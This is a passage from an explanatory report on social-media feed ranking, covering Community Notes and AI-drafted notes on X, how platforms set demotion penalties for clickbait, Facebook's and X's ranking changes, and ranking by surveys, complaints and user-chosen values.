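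The Oversight Board published its opinion on Meta's plans in March 2026, after Meta asked which countries should not get notes. The Board expressed "serious doubts" that notes could do much about harmful misinformation, because so few appear and they appear so late. It also pointed out that notes depend on fact-checkers, whose articles are among the sources contributors cite most. It didn't judge how well the US programme works or whether fact-checking is better. It advised that, at least at first, Meta keep notes out of countries in conflict, countries with repressive governments and places with a history of large disinformation networks.

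In September, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, where it intends to phase out fact-checking once it is confident that notes work. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported that the Oversight Board urged Meta to keep both.

### Do notes slow a post down?

A note on a post can discourage people from sharing it. The best evidence comes from Twitter's own randomised tests, in which only some users saw notes on tweets. Wojcik and colleagues report that those users were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the tweets. A note doesn't change a post's ranking score directly, but since likes and reposts feed into ranking, getting fewer of them may also reduce the post's reach.

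Studies of whole posts have produced less consistent results. Miller and colleagues cite one that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared, and another that estimated an average 62% reduction in spread. But *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that some of the researchers behind the larger estimate had also found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

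Timing may explain much of the conflict. Suppose a misleading post would get 10,000 reposts without a note, and a note cuts later reposts by 46%.

| Reposts before the note appears | Reposts prevented | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3,680 | 37% |
| 8,000 | 920 | 9% |

The note is equally persuasive in both rows, but in the second, most of the spread happens before the note appears. A study that measures only what happens after a note appears will find a large effect in either case, while one that measures total engagement may find almost none. A platform can therefore reduce exposure more by publishing notes sooner than by making them slightly more convincing.

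Notes also make authors more likely to delete misleading posts, but the replies that remain become angrier. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared people whose posts had received a public note between October 2022 and June 2024 with similar people whose posts had notes proposed but never shown. It detected no reduction in misleading posts afterwards. A strike might deter people more, since it reduces their reach, but this study didn't test strikes.

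### Notes drafted by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes. The programs must pass quality checks before volunteers see their notes, and those that do well may submit more. People still do all the rating, and the same algorithm determines which notes appear.

AI now writes many of the Community Notes that X users see. Miller and colleagues report that a program they built, the Community Writer, produced 52% of all published notes in June 2026. The number of notes published each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Much of this increase seems to come from notes on posts that would otherwise have had none, because 42% of the posts with a published note had notes only from AI.

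R Street found that X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human notes. But in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of one AI writer, human notes were more likely to be published, although raters judged fewer AI notes unhelpful (1.12%, against 4.13% for human notes). The AI writer tended to submit later, so its notes collected fewer ratings. The Community Writer has largely overcome this problem and submits the first note on 60% of the posts where it competes with other writers.

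These success rates partly reflect which posts the programs choose. The Community Writer uses a model to predict which posts are likely to get a published note, and deletes its own notes if early ratings are poor. This saves volunteers' time, but it could steer the program towards claims that are easy to agree on. So far, AI writers don't seem to succeed only by avoiding politics. Of the notes on political subjects in R Street's data, X published 15.8% of those written by AI and 5.7% of those written by humans, though the AI writers may still have picked less disputed claims.

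AI writers also need sources to cite, and they rely heavily on news agencies and fact-checking sites. The Community Writer can decline to write a note when it can't find adequate sources. It might correct the flooded hospital photo within minutes if a fact-checker had already traced the picture. For the clinic post, it would need a council record or a local news report.

Meta told the Oversight Board that it doesn't plan to accept notes from AI programs. Contributors may use AI to help write a note, but a person has to submit it. The Board favours caution because many AI systems learn from similar data and might frame disputes in similar ways, crowding out minority views. Someone could also train a program to favour one side while sounding neutral. Human ratings offer some protection against this, but there are already too few volunteers to rate the existing notes.

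## Setting how strongly to demote

A classifier produces only a probability, so a platform must still decide how far to demote a post with a given probability. The table compares four ways to do this, using the invented posts from earlier, A (the teasing headline), B (the solid report) and C (the friend's update). Suppose a classifier gives them clickbait probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.

| Design | Rule in this example | A | B | C | Order |
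|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demotion | None | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 | A, B, C |
| Fixed cut | Halve the score of any post with a probability of 0.7 or more | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.22 | B, C, A |
| Proportional penalty | Cut each score by half its clickbait probability | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.22 | B, C, A |
| Fewer engagement terms | Ignore predicted comments and shares on political posts (here A and B) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 | C, A, B |
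| More good content | Add 0.05 to any post that a model rates as informative (here B) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.22 | B, A, C |

A fixed cut is easy to explain and check. But a post at 0.69 loses nothing while one at 0.71 loses half its ranking score, so a publisher can sometimes escape the penalty by changing a word or two. A doubtful case just above the threshold also loses as much as a certain one.

A proportional penalty has no such jump, but it needs accurate probabilities, meaning that about 80% of posts scored 0.8 are clickbait. Perspective's toxicity scores, for example, would have needed correcting first. Facebook had a classifier that suited this design. According to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*, it estimated how likely a fact-checker was to rate a post false, using signals such as disbelieving comments and the record of the Page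 that shared it. Meta switched this system off in the United States in 2025.

A platform that removes engagement terms has to identify a post's topic but not its quality. In the example, removing comments and shares backfires because they supplied almost two thirds of the report's score (B) but only a third of the clickbait's (A). Without them, the clickbait scores twice as high as the report.

The last design leaves A's score alone and raises B's. Cunningham and colleagues report that LinkedIn gives credit to posts predicted to share "knowledge and advice", and that YouTube uses a similar prediction for authoritative videos. Researchers have also tested adding news from outside to people's feeds. But places in a feed are limited, so boosting some posts pushes others down, including good posts that the model fails to recognise.

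### Strength and false alarms

The proportional penalty in the table uses this formula, with a strength of 0.5:

New score = old score × (1 − strength × probability)

The strength is the share of its score that a post would lose if it were certainly clickbait. Suppose an honest post is worth its full score, S, and a clickbait post is worth only (1 − strength) × S. If the probability of clickbait is p, the post's expected worth is:

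(1 − p) × S + p × (1 − strength) × S = S × (1 − strength × p)

So a platform that picks a strength of 0.5 is judging that clickbait is worth half as much as its predicted engagement suggests.

A and B start with similar scores, so A falls below B at a strength of about 0.09. It falls below C at about 0.33. B's own probability is small, so even at a strength of 1, B scores 0.25 and stays ahead of C.

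Now suppose the classifier makes a mistake and gives B a probability of 0.8 as well, perhaps because its headline sounds dramatic.

| Strength | A | B, scored correctly | B, after a false alarm | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

At a strength of 0.2, B stays in second place despite the false alarm. At 0.5, B drops to last, and someone who reads only two posts misses the report but still sees the clickbait. A stronger penalty can't correct this, because A and B lose the same share of their scores.

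If 5% of the headlines in a feed were clickbait, about six in ten of the *ClickGuard* detector's flags would be wrong, so halving the score of every flagged post would mostly demote honest headlines. A penalty proportional to each post's probability of being clickbait accounts for these false alarms if the platform has adjusted the probabilities to its own feed. The average flagged post would then have a probability of about 0.4, so a penalty strength of 0.5 would lower its score by 20%.

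The penalty can also depend on whether the user follows the post's author. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code that X published in August 2026, describes separate visibility rules for followed accounts and strangers. X skips 26 checks when the user follows the author. It can therefore use a spam classifier that catches more spam but also raises more false alarms, and apply it mainly to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. These rules hide posts instead of demoting them, but the same reasoning would justify demoting posts from followed accounts less.

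### Why a demoted post can still come first

At a strength of 0.5, A still ranks first for a user who follows few accounts and whose next-best candidate scores 0.15. Only a strength above 0.625 would move A out of first place.

Clickbait also needs a stronger penalty in the feeds of frequent clickers. For the user described earlier who clicks twice as often on everything, A scores 0.50, B 0.38 and C 0.27. A falls below B only at a strength of about 0.33 and below C at about 0.58. Using the same strength for everyone therefore does least for the people whose feeds contain the most clickbait. Similarly, the Knight First Amendment Institute wrote of Twitter's code that multiplying a post's score by two to four doesn't multiply its reach by the same amount, because the effect depends on the user and the post.

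The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), based on leaked documents, reported that Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered bad, which usually pushed the post far down the feed. But in 2019, a Facebook data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion, and half of that was still enough to come first. Nieman Lab (2021) quotes one employee's reaction: "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." "Civic" was Facebook's term for political and social content.

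A platform can prevent this by capping scores before it applies the penalty. It could also add a final rule that keeps flagged posts out of the first few places, though this would do more harm to posts flagged by mistake.

Negative scores cause a different problem, because cutting them by a percentage moves a post up instead of down. On X, a post's score can fall below zero because predicted reports and mutes have large negative weights. Cutting a score of −0.10 by 40% would raise it to −0.06. According to JOPR, X avoids this by compressing negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, below the scores of all other posts, before it applies its other multipliers.

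### Engagement near the limit of what is allowed

The right strength also depends on how much extra engagement bad posts attract. In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, claimed on a call with reporters that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules (Bloomberg News, *Facebook changes algorithm to reduce viral posts*, 2018). In a Facebook post at the time, he added that this happens wherever the company draws the line, and even when people say afterwards that they don't like the content.

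If Zuckerberg was right, stricter rules wouldn't solve the problem, because posts just inside the new limit would become the most engaging. He proposed reversing the curve instead. According to Packt's *Facebook plans to change its algorithm to demote borderline content*, Facebook would train AI systems to detect "borderline" posts and distribute them less. Search Engine Journal took the term to include clickbait. Reach would fall as posts became more sensational, so publishers would no longer gain from approaching the limit.

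The penalty has to grow faster than engagement to reverse the curve. A fixed cut may not be enough, as these invented scores show.

| Post | Score without a penalty | After halving borderline posts | After a rising penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the limit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fairly close | 14 | 7 | 14 × 0.60 = 8.4 |
| Very close | 24 | 12 | 24 × 0.25 = 6 |
| Just inside | 40 | 20 | 40 × 0.10 = 4 |

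After halving, the post just inside the limit still scores twice as much as the harmless one, so a publisher still gains by provoking people. Under the rising penalty, a post's reach falls as it gets closer to the limit. However, the classifier must then judge how close a post is to the limit, which is harder than deciding whether it is borderline. If it wrongly places an honest post near the limit, that post loses 90% of its score.

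Zuckerberg's claim rests on Facebook's own research, but other platforms have seen something similar. Many participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, though not everywhere, and several thought the link was stronger for political and health content. An internal Facebook analysis from 2019 also found that these posts were more likely to score as low quality on the company's own system. This supports part of Zuckerberg's claim, but a low-quality post may not come close to breaking a rule.

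To check whether quality and engagement conflict, a platform should compare all the candidate posts before ranking, not just the posts that people saw. If the ranking rewards both, a poor post reaches the feed only when its predicted engagement is high, while a good post can get in with less. Among the posts people saw, quality and engagement would then appear to conflict even if they were unrelated among all the candidates.

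### What demotion costs at first and later

Demotion should reduce engagement if people engage more with the demoted posts than with others. Cunningham and colleagues describe two tests in which it did at first, but not in the long run.

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed many quality terms from the ranking for a random group | About 0.4% more impressions than other users after one month | Less active than other users after two years |
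| YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered by three months and was above the holdout group's |

Facebook's test removed demotion and YouTube's added it, so their results agree. In Facebook's test, the terms demoting clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show advertisements) had the most effect.

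The evidence comes from leaked documents and company accounts. Facebook's one-month figure is from an internal document, and the two-year result is from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. YouTube's figures come from one of its executives, Cristos Goodrow, quoted in a 2018 book by the investor John Doerr. A company is more likely to talk about a demotion that turned out well than one that didn't.

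The results fit Kleinberg and his co-authors' model, in which people scroll longer through content that appeals to impulse but eventually stop coming back. But neither test measured why people's behaviour changed. Facebook also removed many terms at once, so its result doesn't show how strong any one penalty should be. The results may not apply to toxicity, since hiding toxic posts reduced engagement in a shorter experiment.

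A team that chose a strength from launch tests of a week or two would tend to make the penalty too weak, because tests that short capture the downsides of demotion but miss its benefit. It could instead give several random groups different strengths and keep those strengths fixed for at least three months.

Some changes don't visibly reduce user activity, even at first. From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. When the company eventually cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that people saw less misinformation and graphic violence. According to Nieman Lab, users were just as active as before.

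### Facebook's changes to political posts

In 2021 Facebook removed engagement terms for political content. That February it had started showing less political content to small groups of users in four countries and surveying them. In August, Columbia Journalism Review reported, Facebook said that some engagement signals were better than others at indicating which political posts people valued, and that it would consider more than whether someone was likely to comment or share.

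The actual change was larger than this suggested. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes a January 2023 Wall Street Journal report that Facebook had stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Staff called the approach "defensible" because it didn't suppress particular viewpoints or rely on imprecise AI to pick out bad posts. The change also reduced use of Facebook, which the company accepted.

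This was a change of attitude. An earlier Journal article, included in a hearing record (U.S. Congress, 2021), described Zuckerberg resisting some proposed fixes because he worried they would reduce engagement. He would not launch one similar change if it involved a "material tradeoff".

Late in 2021, Zuckerberg and Meta's board chose the most drastic option, demoting posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Views of content from publishers that Facebook considered high quality, such as CNN and Fox News, fell more than views of content from outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. The share of American users who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at around 60%.

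One likely reason is that established news organisations publish a lot about sensitive topics, so a penalty on those topics affects them heavily. Facebook had been warned in an internal presentation that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, and that they complained mainly about divisiveness and misinformation. By this account, Facebook demoted civic topics even though users were objecting to how some people wrote about them.

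Meta's spokeswoman, however, told The Washington Times (2023) that people wanted less politics overall but still wanted to be able to engage with it if they chose. Meta had nonetheless softened the stronger demotion by then. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs* reported, from the same internal documents, that the stronger demotion had hurt traditional publishers and user satisfaction.

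Outside research also points to a lasting effect on publishers. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked the visibility of news through people's reactions to news outlets' posts, an indirect measure of views, and found a decline over those years. In January 2025 Meta said it would bring civic content back, as Platformer reported in *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*.

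### X's extra credit for replies to friends

X took a different approach to replies in 2026, raising the weight for some posts. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reported in July that people would see more posts from mutuals, meaning accounts they follow that also follow them. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said friends had been appearing too rarely in people's replies, which made the reply section feel like a battleground among strangers.

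In August, after leaving that job, Bier said the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger). He told critics that X had given that prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait about tenfold.

X's published code gives a smaller multiple. JOPR found that the usual reply weight is 5 and that X adds 15 for original posts by mutuals. The total, 20, is four times the usual weight, but the increase applies only to the reply term of the score.

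In the invented example, multiplying the comment weight by four for friends' posts raises C from 0.22 to 0.67 and puts it first. A and B keep their scores, so the clickbait remains ahead of the report. The change needs no classifier and keeps the incentive for conversation. But an angry post from a friend gets the same boost as a kind one, and people with few mutual connections gain little.

Bier's tenfold figure is hard to assess because he didn't explain how X measured ragebait. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports no improvement, but only in one person's feed. X had also reduced the weight of an ordinary reply since 2023, from 27 times that of a like to 10 times, and that earlier change may explain some of any fall in ragebait.

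### When the penalty fails

A software fault can also stop a demotion from working. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on an internal report, describes a fault that Facebook introduced in 2019 but that had no noticeable effect until October 2021, when engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the feed. Facebook was failing to demote posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading false claims, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

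The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times before they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. Facebook had also failed to demote some probable nudity and violence, as well as Russian state media, which it had recently promised to stop recommending.

The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all News Feed views to possible harm. Meta's spokesman, Joe Osborne, confirmed the fault but said it had caused only small, temporary increases in the company's internal measures. According to The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022), he added that it affected "only a very small number of views", because most posts don't qualify for demotion.

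Both descriptions could be accurate. If posts that qualified for demotion made up 2% of views, a fault covering half the feed would affect only 1% of all views. But the increase could still be large for the posts that Facebook most wanted to limit.

The engineers noticed the fault through its effect on views, two years after someone introduced it. To catch such a fault sooner, a platform can record each flagged post's score before and after the penalty and raise an alarm when the two scores match. It can also turn demotion off for a small holdout group of users. If that group sees no more clickbait than everyone else, the penalty isn't working, even if the software appears to run normally.

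People outside the company can't run either check. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, told The Verge that bugs are inevitable in such a large system and that platforms need to be transparent enough for outsiders to help find them.

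## Ranking by what users say they want: surveys, controls and value settings

Platforms usually demote posts that fall into a category they have chosen, such as clickbait or toxicity. They can also ask users which posts they want and rank by the answers, which lowers unwanted posts without anyone having to say what is wrong with them. But few people answer surveys or change their settings, so platforms have to estimate what everyone else would say.

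### From a few answers to everyone's feed

The usual method has four steps.

1. **Ask.** The platform picks users and posts at random and shows a short question, such as "Is this post worth your time?"
2. **Train a model.** The model learns to predict the answers from features of the post, the user and the engagement the post has received.
3. **Predict.** For each user, the model estimates the answer for every candidate post, including the vast majority that nobody was asked about.
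4. **Add the estimate to the ranking score.** The platform gives it a weight, w, as it does with a predicted click.

New score = old score + w × predicted answer

Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop attended by seven platforms, five of which were already using such surveys. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) also describes combining predictions based on behaviour with predictions based on survey answers.

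Random surveys collect little data, but they are harder for a small group to dominate than likes and comments. A small share of users produces most of the likes and comments on a platform, and organised groups can inflate the counts, but nobody can choose which posts a random survey will cover. Surveys still miss people who don't answer them, and those people may want different things from those who do.

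The predictions are also weak. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and users' answers. If both follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation would pick the post a user prefers in about 56 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. If the model is well calibrated, its predictions also stay close to the average, spreading only a fifth as widely as the real answers. This is why the three invented posts from earlier get similar predictions in the next table, even though users might rate them very differently.

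| Post | Old score | Predicted chance of "worth my time" | New score, w = 0.1 | New score, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: teasing headline | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.355 | 0.575 |
| B: solid report | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.345 | 0.605 |
| C: friend's update | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.280 | 0.520 |

At a weight of 0.1, the teasing headline still ranks first, and the report overtakes it only above 0.2. A higher weight gives the survey more influence but also magnifies the model's mistakes. Several platforms found that the same model performed differently on posts about cats and posts about politics, or for different users, so a platform may need to collect extra survey answers where the model predicts poorly.

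Even weak predictions can change what people see. In 2020 Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12% during a 15-day test. The question doesn't mention accuracy, so users' answers could lower a false post's ranking even if they didn't recognise it as false. But a false post that readers believed and enjoyed would not be down-ranked.

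Fifteen days is too short to show whether people come back more often. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence either way.

### How the question changes the answer

Workshop participants had often found that people give significantly different answers when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Survey researchers have long asked about others because people are reluctant to describe themselves candidly.

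Users also answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently. These questions apply different standards, since the first is about the user's own wishes and the second is about the public good. A reader might dislike a report on abuse in a local prison and still think it good for the world. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that users rated the most widely seen posts "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often.

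The answer options matter too. On a five-point scale, people almost always choose 4 or 5, and "worth your time" is so easy a standard to meet that it barely separates a decent post from an excellent one. YouTube addressed this with a lopsided scale that had one negative option ("not good") and four positive ones, rising to "absolutely outstanding".

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that, because wording affects survey answers, a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention. They note that former Facebook employees have claimed the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. An internal document described the question as meant to support demotion models.

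In the company's defence, researchers normally check a new measure against established ones. A platform would have good reason to distrust a survey question if people's answers had no relation to misinformation, clickbait or bullying. Surveys can also show that users share a judgement that would otherwise look like the company's own.

If a company picks a survey question because its answers correlate with the content the company wants to demote, it can't also use that correlation as evidence that users want the content demoted. Suppose a company wants to demote angry political videos. It tries ten questions, finds that those videos score lowest on "Is this post inspiring?", and announces that users have asked for more inspiring posts. Users were never told that their answers would affect the ranking of political videos, and the new ranking would probably also demote accurate reports of floods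 and wars. The company would have a better case if it chose the question before seeing which posts would be demoted, published the wordings it rejected, and asked some users directly whether such posts should appear lower.

### Learning from rare complaints

Platforms can also learn from opinions that users volunteer, for instance by tapping the X in the corner of a post. Such complaints are scarce. Facebook found in 2022 that users gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. The company still trained a model to predict dislikes and added the prediction to its ranking. Survey results improved and inflammatory content became less common, compared with a control group.

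| Measure | Change with predicted dislikes |
|---|---|
| Post is worth your time | +3.3% |
| Post helps people understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Post leads to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of viral inflammatory content | −8% to −10% |

These figures come from leaked documents, but Facebook trained the model on taps and tested it against survey answers. The improvement therefore doesn't just reflect how well the model fits its training data.

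People also complain for strategic reasons. A 2019 study of Twitter found that some users reported posts to benefit themselves or a cause. Platforms limit this by capping the influence of complaints or giving each user a trust score.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used a rare complaint to work out what all the other actions mean. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact, V, about whether a user values an item, and proposed ranking by:

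P(V = 1 | everything the user did with the item)

Nobody observes V, so they needed one action whose meaning they were willing to assume. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that users never press it on an item they value. They called this action the anchor. It follows from that assumption that, for any other action such as a click:

P(V = 1 | action) = 1 − (how often users press the button after that action) / (how often they press it after that action when they don't value the item)

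As an invented example, suppose users press the button on 2% of the items they don't value. If they press it on 1% of the items they clicked, half of the clicked items were unwanted, so a clicked item has a 50% chance of being one the user values. If they press it on 0.2% of the items they replied to, an item with a reply has a 90% chance.

This calculation is complicated by the fact that people often click on an item to find out what it is before they complain. If users press the button on 4% of the unwanted items they have clicked, then the same 1% means that only a quarter of clicked items were unwanted, and a click implies a 75% chance that the user values the item. Milli, Belli and Hardt had this problem when they fitted their model to three days of Twitter notifications, covering millions of users. They had set the starting probability of value at 0.5.

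| Action | Chance of value, ignoring that people click before complaining | Chance of value, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watch the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Reply | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Stay more than 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

The first version made no sense, since it implied that watching a video is a sign of dislike. The second is more plausible, but the researchers arrived at it by correcting the first because its results looked wrong, so its plausibility is only modest evidence that it is right. To estimate how often users complain about items they don't want, they also assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose.

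The figure for replies is doubtful, given the later evidence that people on X often reply to argue, though notifications may draw friendlier replies than a feed does. Milli, Belli and Hardt chose not to report engagement results because they thought a measure of value should differ from engagement. They proposed checking their measure against surveys and seeing whether more users complained or quit, but did neither in that work.

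### Learning from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, needed neither surveys nor complaints. Psychologists use "System 1" for fast, impulsive thinking and "System 2" for the slow, deliberate kind. The researchers, who worked at Meta, reasoned that moreish content may bring someone back within hours, while content they valued keeps bringing them back for much longer. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user either visits or quits, so the platform learns of a problem too late. Here the rate of visits rises and falls gradually:

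λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

- λ(t) is the rate at which the user opens the app at time t, and μ is the rate they would have without any influence from past visits.
- The sum runs over the user's earlier visits, each at a time t′.
- α₁ depends on how moreish the content of that visit was for this user, and α₂ on how much they valued it.
- β₁ and β₂ set how fast each influence fades. The model assumes that β₁ is larger, so the pull of moreish content fades sooner.

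The researchers' simulations used β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If α₁ and α₂ are both 0.25, a visit's moreishness initially adds 1.00 to the rate and its value adds 0.25. One unit of time later, moreishness adds 0.02 and value adds 0.09. The platform fits this curve to a user's history, estimates which kinds of content produce the slow-fading part, and ranks by that part alone.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that enough data will separate the two influences if they fade at different rates and certain other conditions hold. One condition is that a session's content doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Real feeds probably violate it, because they keep adjusting to earlier visits.

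The tests used only simulated users. Ranking by estimated value achieved the highest possible value, while ranking by engagement achieved about half as much once moreishness and value conflicted even slightly. But when Agarwal and colleagues made the influences of moreishness and value fade at the same rate, the method could no longer tell them apart. A lasting habit would cause this problem in practice, and they acknowledge that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals.

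The method also needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from one simulated user. Someone who opens an app 20 times a day would take 140 years to produce that many visits. A platform could accept rougher estimates or pool similar users, as the researchers suggest, but pooling would blur the individual differences that the method is meant to find.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which is about controlling recommenders in ordinary language, and *Recommender System as Slow and Fast Thinkers* (2026) have since cited the idea. For a platform choosing a method today, Facebook's predicted-dislike model has the better evidence, because it changed what real users saw and how they rated it.

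### Controls and the power of defaults

A platform could let people set their own rankings instead of guessing what they want, but on most platforms at the workshop, only a few percent of users used any control other than following an account. Research at Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. One platform showed that making controls more prominent could increase participation up to tenfold, but if fewer than 5% of users participated to begin with, most would still not take part.

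Defaults have a much larger effect. Meta once considered hiding the number of likes on posts. According to a 2021 internal document quoted in a court case, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, the default decided the outcome for about a third of people. The document also implies that 65% switched the counts back on, so people do find a control when the default bothers them enough. If a platform demotes clickbait by default and few users opt out, it can therefore conclude that most don't strongly object, but not that they would have asked for the demotion.

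### Choosing values instead of topics

Ordinary controls deal with one post, account or topic at a time. Language models can label broader qualities, which lets a user ask for more kindness or less showing off across the whole feed. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, using the same 19 basic values as the earlier study of 715 X users. GPT-4o scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gave each value a weight from −1 to 1. A post's ranking score was the weighted sum of its value scores, just as engagement-based ranking uses a weighted sum of predicted engagements.

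If a user sets the weight for caring to 1 and for reputation to −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for reputation gets a total of 3 points. On average, GPT-4o's labels were closer to the human consensus than a single human rater's were.

In the first experiment, 141 Americans saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 89.7% when the value was caring, but 47.1% when it was not upsetting other people.

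In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved several. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with the person's questionnaire answers. People had therefore set the sliders partly by their general values, though filling in the questionnaire just beforehand may have prompted them to be consistent.

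Both experiments mainly measured recognition and effort, so neither shows that people preferred the feed they had made. The drop to 61.5% suggests that users with several settings would struggle to notice if a platform applied them badly.

*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2026) offered a longer list of values. The researchers collected 145 values from six sources, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a set of values for Reddit communities, then cut the list to 78 by removing values that a model couldn't judge from a single post or that overlapped heavily. A browser extension re-ranked people's X feeds as they used them. In a check of 12 of the values, the language model's judgments of whether a post expressed the value matched human ratings 81.2% of the time.

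Ten of 12 people interviewed preferred the full library to a shorter list. But all of them had tried the shorter list first, so they had already had some practice by the time they saw the library. One participant saw a lot of politics after the first attempt, worked out which settings might be the cause, and changed them.

The researchers then gave 257 people either the full library or one of the six lists, with ten minutes to use the feed and adjust it. The 44 people with the full library set roughly 38 values each, about half of the total. They most often raised "knowledge, informativeness" (72.3%) and most often lowered "collectivism" and "spam, reposts, bots" (43.2% each). The extension showed everyone in this group the same five values at the start, including knowledge and collectivism, which probably contributed to how often people adjusted those two.

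The menu also affected how much weight participants gave to equality, which averaged 0.50 when it appeared in a short list and 0.07 when it appeared in the full library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with the library could choose something more precise, such as tolerance or compassion. They may be right, but a platform relying on these settings would have concluded that users care a great deal about equality in their feeds if it had offered the short list, and hardly at all if it had offered the library.

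Both systems also re-ranked only posts that X's engagement ranking had already selected for the "For You" feed, so a user who asks for more wisdom gets the wisest posts from that selection.

### Telling the feed what you want

Users can't make requests such as "more smartphone reviews but fewer promotional videos" with sliders, but in October 2026 Facebook introduced controls that let them do so. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) explains that users can manage a list of topics for their main feed and for Reels, Facebook's short videos, or write in their own words what they want more or less of. A language model interprets the request, and recommendations change within the same session. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Facebook would also ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested".

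Facebook adds the request to the thousands of behavioural signals it already uses. Kumari (2026) points out in *Tired of AI slop?* that Facebook's ranking systems still decide what appears. If a user asks for less outrage but keeps reading it, those systems have to weigh the request against the behaviour, and Meta didn't explain how in its announcement. It also gave no figures on how many people use the controls or like the results. Some participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had expected language models to make controls more popular, while others doubted that people who rarely press a button would write out a request.

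Threads, another Meta platform, has a more public version. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes how users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want, such as more posts during a live basketball game. According to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, the effect lasts 72 hours. This time limit suits temporary interests and limits the harm from a badly chosen request. Public requests seem a poor way to get honest answers, because people may ask for what they think will look good to their followers.

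### Do settings capture reflection?

One advantage of a setting over a click or a survey answer is that the user knows it will change their feed. The *Alexandria* participant who traced unwanted politics back to their own choices was doing something close to reflection, based on evidence they could see. In the other study, people who chose their values also tended to avoid raising conflicting values together, such as tradition and independent thought.

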